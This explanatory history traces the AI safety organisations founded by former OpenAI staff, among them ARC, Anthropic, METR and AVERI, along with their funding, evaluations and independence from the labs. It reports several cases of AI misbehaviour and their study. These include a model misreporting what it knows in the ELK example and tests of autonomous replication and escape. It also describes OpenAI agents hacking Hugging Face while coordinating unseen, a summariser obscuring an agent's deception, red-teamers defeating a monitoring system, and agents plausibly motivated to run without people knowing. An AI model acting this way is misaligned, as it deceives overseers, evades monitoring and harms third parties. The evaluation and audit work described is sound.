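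## Which organisations of the 2020s came out of these teams?

Former members of OpenAI's safety and policy teams founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Anthropic, METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Anthropic, by far the largest, is a company, and the other three are nonprofits. The DeepMind recruits listed earlier have apparently founded nothing similar since they joined.

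| Organisation | Start | Founder's time at OpenAI | Legal form | First agenda | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | April 2021 | Paul Christiano, 2017 to 2021 | Nonprofit | Theory of alignment | Over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Dario Amodei, 2016 to 2020, with about ten colleagues | Public-benefit corporation | Making large models steerable, interpretable and robust | $124 million from investors |
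| METR | 2022, inside ARC; independent from December 2023 | Beth Barnes, about 2019 to 2022 | Nonprofit | Testing whether models could survive and copy themselves | About $17 million in October 2024 |
| AVERI | 2025; public launch in January 2026 | Miles Brundage, by February 2019 to 2024 | Nonprofit | Standards for outside audits of AI companies | $7.5 million |

### The Alignment Research Center

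After leaving OpenAI, Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for "intent alignment", which means getting an AI system to try to do what people want (*Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, 2021). He wanted to start with a small team of theorists, and expected to later test their methods on real systems and help the labs adopt them. He thought there was a good chance of big improvements within a few years, and a good chance that leading labs would use them.

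In 2018 Christiano had said that the only practical way to get alignment research used was for alignment researchers to help build the powerful system. Now he expected labs to use work from a nonprofit. This hope was more reasonable for him than for most founders, because he had just spent four years at one leading lab and his former colleagues were starting another.

In early 2022 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted one or two more, according to its job advertisement, *ARC is hiring*. They were looking for alignment methods that would keep working however large and capable models became. They recommended their report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as the best introduction to this work.

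In that report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may have worked out what happened, but if people reward it for answers that look right to them, it can learn to say that the diamond is safe. ARC wanted a way to train the system to report what it knows instead. Christiano knew this weakness of human feedback well from his work on RLHF.

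ARC was cheap to run, needing no paid labellers and few computers. By July 2022 it had received just over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. That was half the size of Ought's first grant in 2018.

The Alignment Research Center still does theory, and now works on formal explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. In 2021 Christiano hoped for big improvements, but in September 2026 he still called alignment "a difficult technical problem" in a statement for the OpenAI Foundation.

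### Anthropic

A month after Christiano's announcement, Anthropic (2021) reported raising $124 million, about 19 times Farquhar's estimate of what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested.

Tallinn and Moskovitz were also two of the largest donors to AI safety, Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from him. So some of the funders of alignment nonprofits also helped fund a new frontier lab. Because they received shares in return, the size of their investment is not a good measure of what they would have given to a nonprofit with the same research plan.

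Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' profits against a stated public purpose. It told investors it would focus on research at first. It planned to make large models more reliable, build tools for understanding them, and integrate human feedback more closely into the models' development and use.

Anthropic's announcement lists seven pieces of earlier research by its team, six of them from the team's years at OpenAI: GPT-3, Circuits, multimodal neurons (which respond to the same idea in pictures and in words), scaling laws, a study of how fast AI's use of computing was growing, and learning from human preferences. The seventh, *Concrete Problems*, is older. Anthropic had no product when it was seeking $124 million, and this record was the best reason to believe that it could build what it promised.

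They also left as a group that already knew how to work together. A founder from outside would have needed years to find people that good and learn to work with them. Christiano left alone, so he had to start by recruiting.

By its second round of investment, Anthropic had about 40 people. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round, and Tallinn invested again.

Anthropic's founders had reason to doubt that donors could fund it as a nonprofit, because they had seen OpenAI try. OpenAI raised about as much from donors in its first four years as Anthropic raised in a single round, and still turned to investors to pay for computing. Anthropic's founders had the same need and even less reason to expect donors to meet it.

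### METR and the tests of GPT-4

In 2022 ARC hired Barnes and started ARC Evals, a project to find out whether outsiders could usefully test the most advanced models. PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, which reproduces part of METR's own account, says that Christiano continued to focus on his research. An early web page for ARC Evals describes the project as largely separate from ARC's other work. Christiano advised it, as did Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

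Barnes and her team started with what they called autonomous replication. A model with this ability could keep itself running on a rented server, get hold of money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. They tested it on smaller tasks that seemed necessary for this:

1. They connected the model to tools such as a remote computer and a web browser, explained the tools, and gave it a task. One example was to install the best open-source language model it could find.
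2. The model reasoned in writing and chose an action.
3. A person looked at the action. If it was safe and legal, they carried it out. If not, they made up a realistic result. When the model tried to email a stranger, for instance, the message went to one of the researchers, who wrote back.
4. The model saw the result and chose its next action.
5. If the model kept getting stuck, the team made small changes to its instructions and tried again.

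If a model can't do the basic steps of escaping, it probably can't escape, so it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way. This argument depends on the testers having drawn out the model's full abilities. A model may fail because nobody has trained it for the task, and a thief or a careless customer might later do that training.

OpenAI gave ARC access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The team could use several early versions, but OpenAI did not let them fine-tune the model (train it further on their own tasks). They therefore lacked one of the best ways to check whether the model truly could not do a task it had failed. ARC Evals reported that even the most capable public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps towards replication, but it called its methods "early-stage and experimental" and did not yet consider any of its evaluations authoritative.

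According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC was one of more than 50 outside experts whom OpenAI consulted about GPT-4. OpenAI did not have to follow their advice. TIME made ARC sound more powerful in 2023, when it wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "ask ARC" when they want to know whether to release a model. ARC Evals wrote that the decision to build or release a really dangerous system "can't lie only with the company that creates it."

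TIME also asked Christiano whether ARC had got this work through his personal relationships. He answered that the case for such tests was strong enough for labs to want them anyway, but that being on good terms with people at OpenAI and Anthropic "made it particularly easy". He added that these were probably the two companies most interested in being tested.

METR's record since then fits both parts of his answer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Companies cooperated with 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI, where Barnes and Christiano used to work, or Anthropic, which their former colleagues founded. The other three are about Chinese models that anyone can download.

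That could reflect friendship or which companies cared most about safety. METR's later work helps somewhat to distinguish the two explanations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that, for a separate report that year, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had a reputation of its own. Christiano's relationships probably got the work started a year or two sooner and mattered less afterwards.

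Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, came from a doctorate at the University of Tübingen and had never worked on a lab's safety team. Apollo still got to test OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, little more than a year after he founded it. But OpenAI was already used to outside testers by then, so Apollo's access doesn't show that someone OpenAI didn't know could have got the same access in 2022.

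ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and became METR that December. Also in September, it explained what it thought companies should put in a responsible scaling policy, a set of promises about the protections they will have in place before their models gain certain dangerous abilities. Its early web page had suggested similar voluntary standards for security, monitoring and alignment. By February 2025, METR had listed safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, where its founders had no particular history.

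METR's work is a reasonable example of people influencing several labs from outside, though other groups also pushed for such policies, and companies can publish promises without keeping them. Leike had argued in 2019 that anyone who wanted to affect how AGI turned out should be part of the project building it. Barnes and her colleagues reached more companies from a nonprofit than they could have as employees of a single company, but they needed their lab experience to know what to ask for.

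METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million in funding for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, of which METR's share was about $17 million. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

### Into government, and into auditing

By 2023 Christiano thought that labs would need outside pressure before they adopted responsible policies, and he told TIME that governments should take an active interest. He then joined the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has worked there under two administrations, evaluating advanced models for abilities that affect national security, among other things.

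Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and became its chief scientist. He has worked on debate at OpenAI, DeepMind and the institute.

Few civil servants had ever trained a large language model, so it made sense for governments to hire people from the labs. This means that officials sometimes check the work of friends who are still at the labs.

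Brundage chose a nonprofit when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He co-founded AVERI the next year and launched it publicly on 15 January 2026. In Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, he explains what his years at OpenAI had taught him. Nobody forces AI companies to let outside experts check their safety, he told Kahn, so "They kind of write their own rules." (Kahn gives him seven years at the company, which would mean he arrived around the end of 2017.)

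Brundage wants auditors to check AI companies' safety and security roughly as accountants check their finances. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, by people who can see information the public can't. AVERI develops standards and tools, tries them out with companies, and looks for ways to make companies want audits. For example, insurers could demand an audit before covering an AI company, and large customers or investors could demand one too. AVERI does not plan to become a large auditing firm.

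A paper that Brundage wrote with more than 30 co-authors grades audits from Level 1 to Level 4. Level 1 is much like the limited-access outside testing that labs already arrange. Level 4 would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on. ARC's tests of GPT-4 would be near the bottom of this scale.

By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The full budget comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs. AVERI is a think tank, yet it plans to spend nearly as much per head as OpenAI did in 2017. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes safety standards and would benefit if someone checked whether companies followed them.

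Current and former employees of the big labs have also given money to AVERI, though no executives have. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried." He says that no single donor provides most of the money. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered AVERI free use of their models.

AVERI may find it harder to recruit people than to raise money. Kahn points out that few people understand both the technology and the governance side of auditing, and that the companies they would audit often offer them very well-paid jobs. To address this, Brundage proposes building mixed teams of people from accounting firms, computer security firms, safety nonprofits and universities.

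### Redwood, and the founders who came from elsewhere

Redwood Research is a borderline case. Buck Shlegeris had co-written the 2018 amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, but he was on MIRI's staff before he helped run Redwood. Daniel Ziegler joined Redwood after he left OpenAI, but as an employee, not a founder. Redwood probably benefited from both of them, but calling it an offshoot of OpenAI's safety team would overstate the connection.

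Redwood's closest ties to the labs today are through METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has worked for METR as a contractor. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about.

Some founders of other well-known organisations had never been on the staff of either safety team. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave of FAR AI came from doctorates at Berkeley, though Gleave had done research with Jan Leike and Shane Legg as a student. Connor Leahy of Conjecture came from the volunteer group EleutherAI.

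The main count earlier gave 24 independent organisations founded from 2021 to 2024. Only two of them, ARC and METR (8%), certainly had founders from one of the lab teams. Adding Redwood raises the share to 13%. A very generous count could also include FAR AI and Transluce, whose co-founder Jacob Steinhardt helped write *Concrete Problems* as a student, bringing the total to five organisations, or 21%.

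That total excludes Anthropic because it is a frontier lab, and AVERI because it came later and works on policy. Adding both to the strict count brings the share to 4 out of 26, or 15%. The founders of the smallest groups are hard to trace, and a few may have worked at OpenAI or DeepMind as interns or engineers, so these percentages could be somewhat low.

On any of these counts, at least three quarters of the new organisations came from elsewhere. Most of the field's growth in the 2020s would probably have happened without the former lab researchers. But their organisations are much more prominent than one would expect from their number. METR is one of only three organisations in the main count that clearly have more than 15 staff, and Anthropic employs more safety researchers than any other lab, according to the 2025 estimates used earlier.

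The two independent ones are not really separate cases either. METR began inside ARC, so both depended on Christiano's decision to leave.

### Do these ties weaken independence?

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

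METR's good relations with OpenAI helped. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after the data from their first visit proved inadequate. It also let them use its models for free, which would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices. An organisation that OpenAI did not know or trust would have had little chance of reading these records within weeks of the attack.

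The terms drew a good deal of criticism in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*. One commenter complained that the investigators could study only the week of 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been active before and after it. The seven agreed questions did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had removed its own researchers' access to that model too.

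Because they had so little time, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to read the agents' records. One version of GPT-5.6 had played a small part in the attack. In at least one case, GPT-5.6's summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. Wijk and his colleagues found no evidence that it had done this on purpose, and they disclosed the problem themselves.

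Another commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove passages from it and could refuse to invite METR back. They thought the investigators had done a great job in the circumstances, but wanted a neutral body with the kind of access the US government's transport accident investigators have. They thought the law should force companies to agree to this if they refused.

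Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about the material they saw, but it doesn't help with the questions they were not allowed to ask.

METR had set itself a much higher standard a month earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal that investigators find out whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different conditions, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a shorter investigation could quickly give the public some basic facts. The latter fairly describes what it delivered in August. One of LessWrong's curators defended the report in the same way, writing that it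 was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's version.

Most of these complaints are about METR's dependence on OpenAI for access, which is a different problem from personal ties. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator with no friends at OpenAI would be just as dependent. A law guaranteeing access would help, but companies would still have a fair reason to be careful about whom they let in. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

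Personal ties are harder to regulate by law. In its early days, ARC Evals tested Anthropic's models while taking advice from Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president, and from Christiano, who had worked for years with Anthropic's founders. Such ties can matter even when everyone is honest, because people find it easier to believe reassuring things about friends and may criticise them more gently than they would strangers.

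METR's published work gives little sign that it is mainly trying to please the labs. In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in 2026, it concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without people knowing. It has also published weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. On 30 September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack.

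In the cases described here, no lab is known to have cut off an evaluator's access after a harsh report, and no evaluator is known to have dropped a finding to keep its access. Either would be the strongest evidence for the critics, but findings that METR kept to itself would not appear in this record. There is also no known case in which METR's testing stopped a company from releasing a model, which would be the best evidence that the access is worth the loss of independence.

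Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. According to the Foundation's announcement, he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, which Axios reported less exactly as joining that board.

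He is one of the few people who have worked on safety at a lab, at a nonprofit and in government. If OpenAI's board is going to question the company's engineers about safety, he is an obvious person to include. METR would probably prefer him to someone who has never run an evaluation.

According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he used to be one of METR's advisers and board members but no longer has any connection with it. He is still a senior adviser at CAISI, but he will recuse himself from everything there that concerns OpenAI and from all evaluations of any company's AI models. That is the right way to handle the conflict of interest, but the appointment means that the US government can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators to evaluate models.
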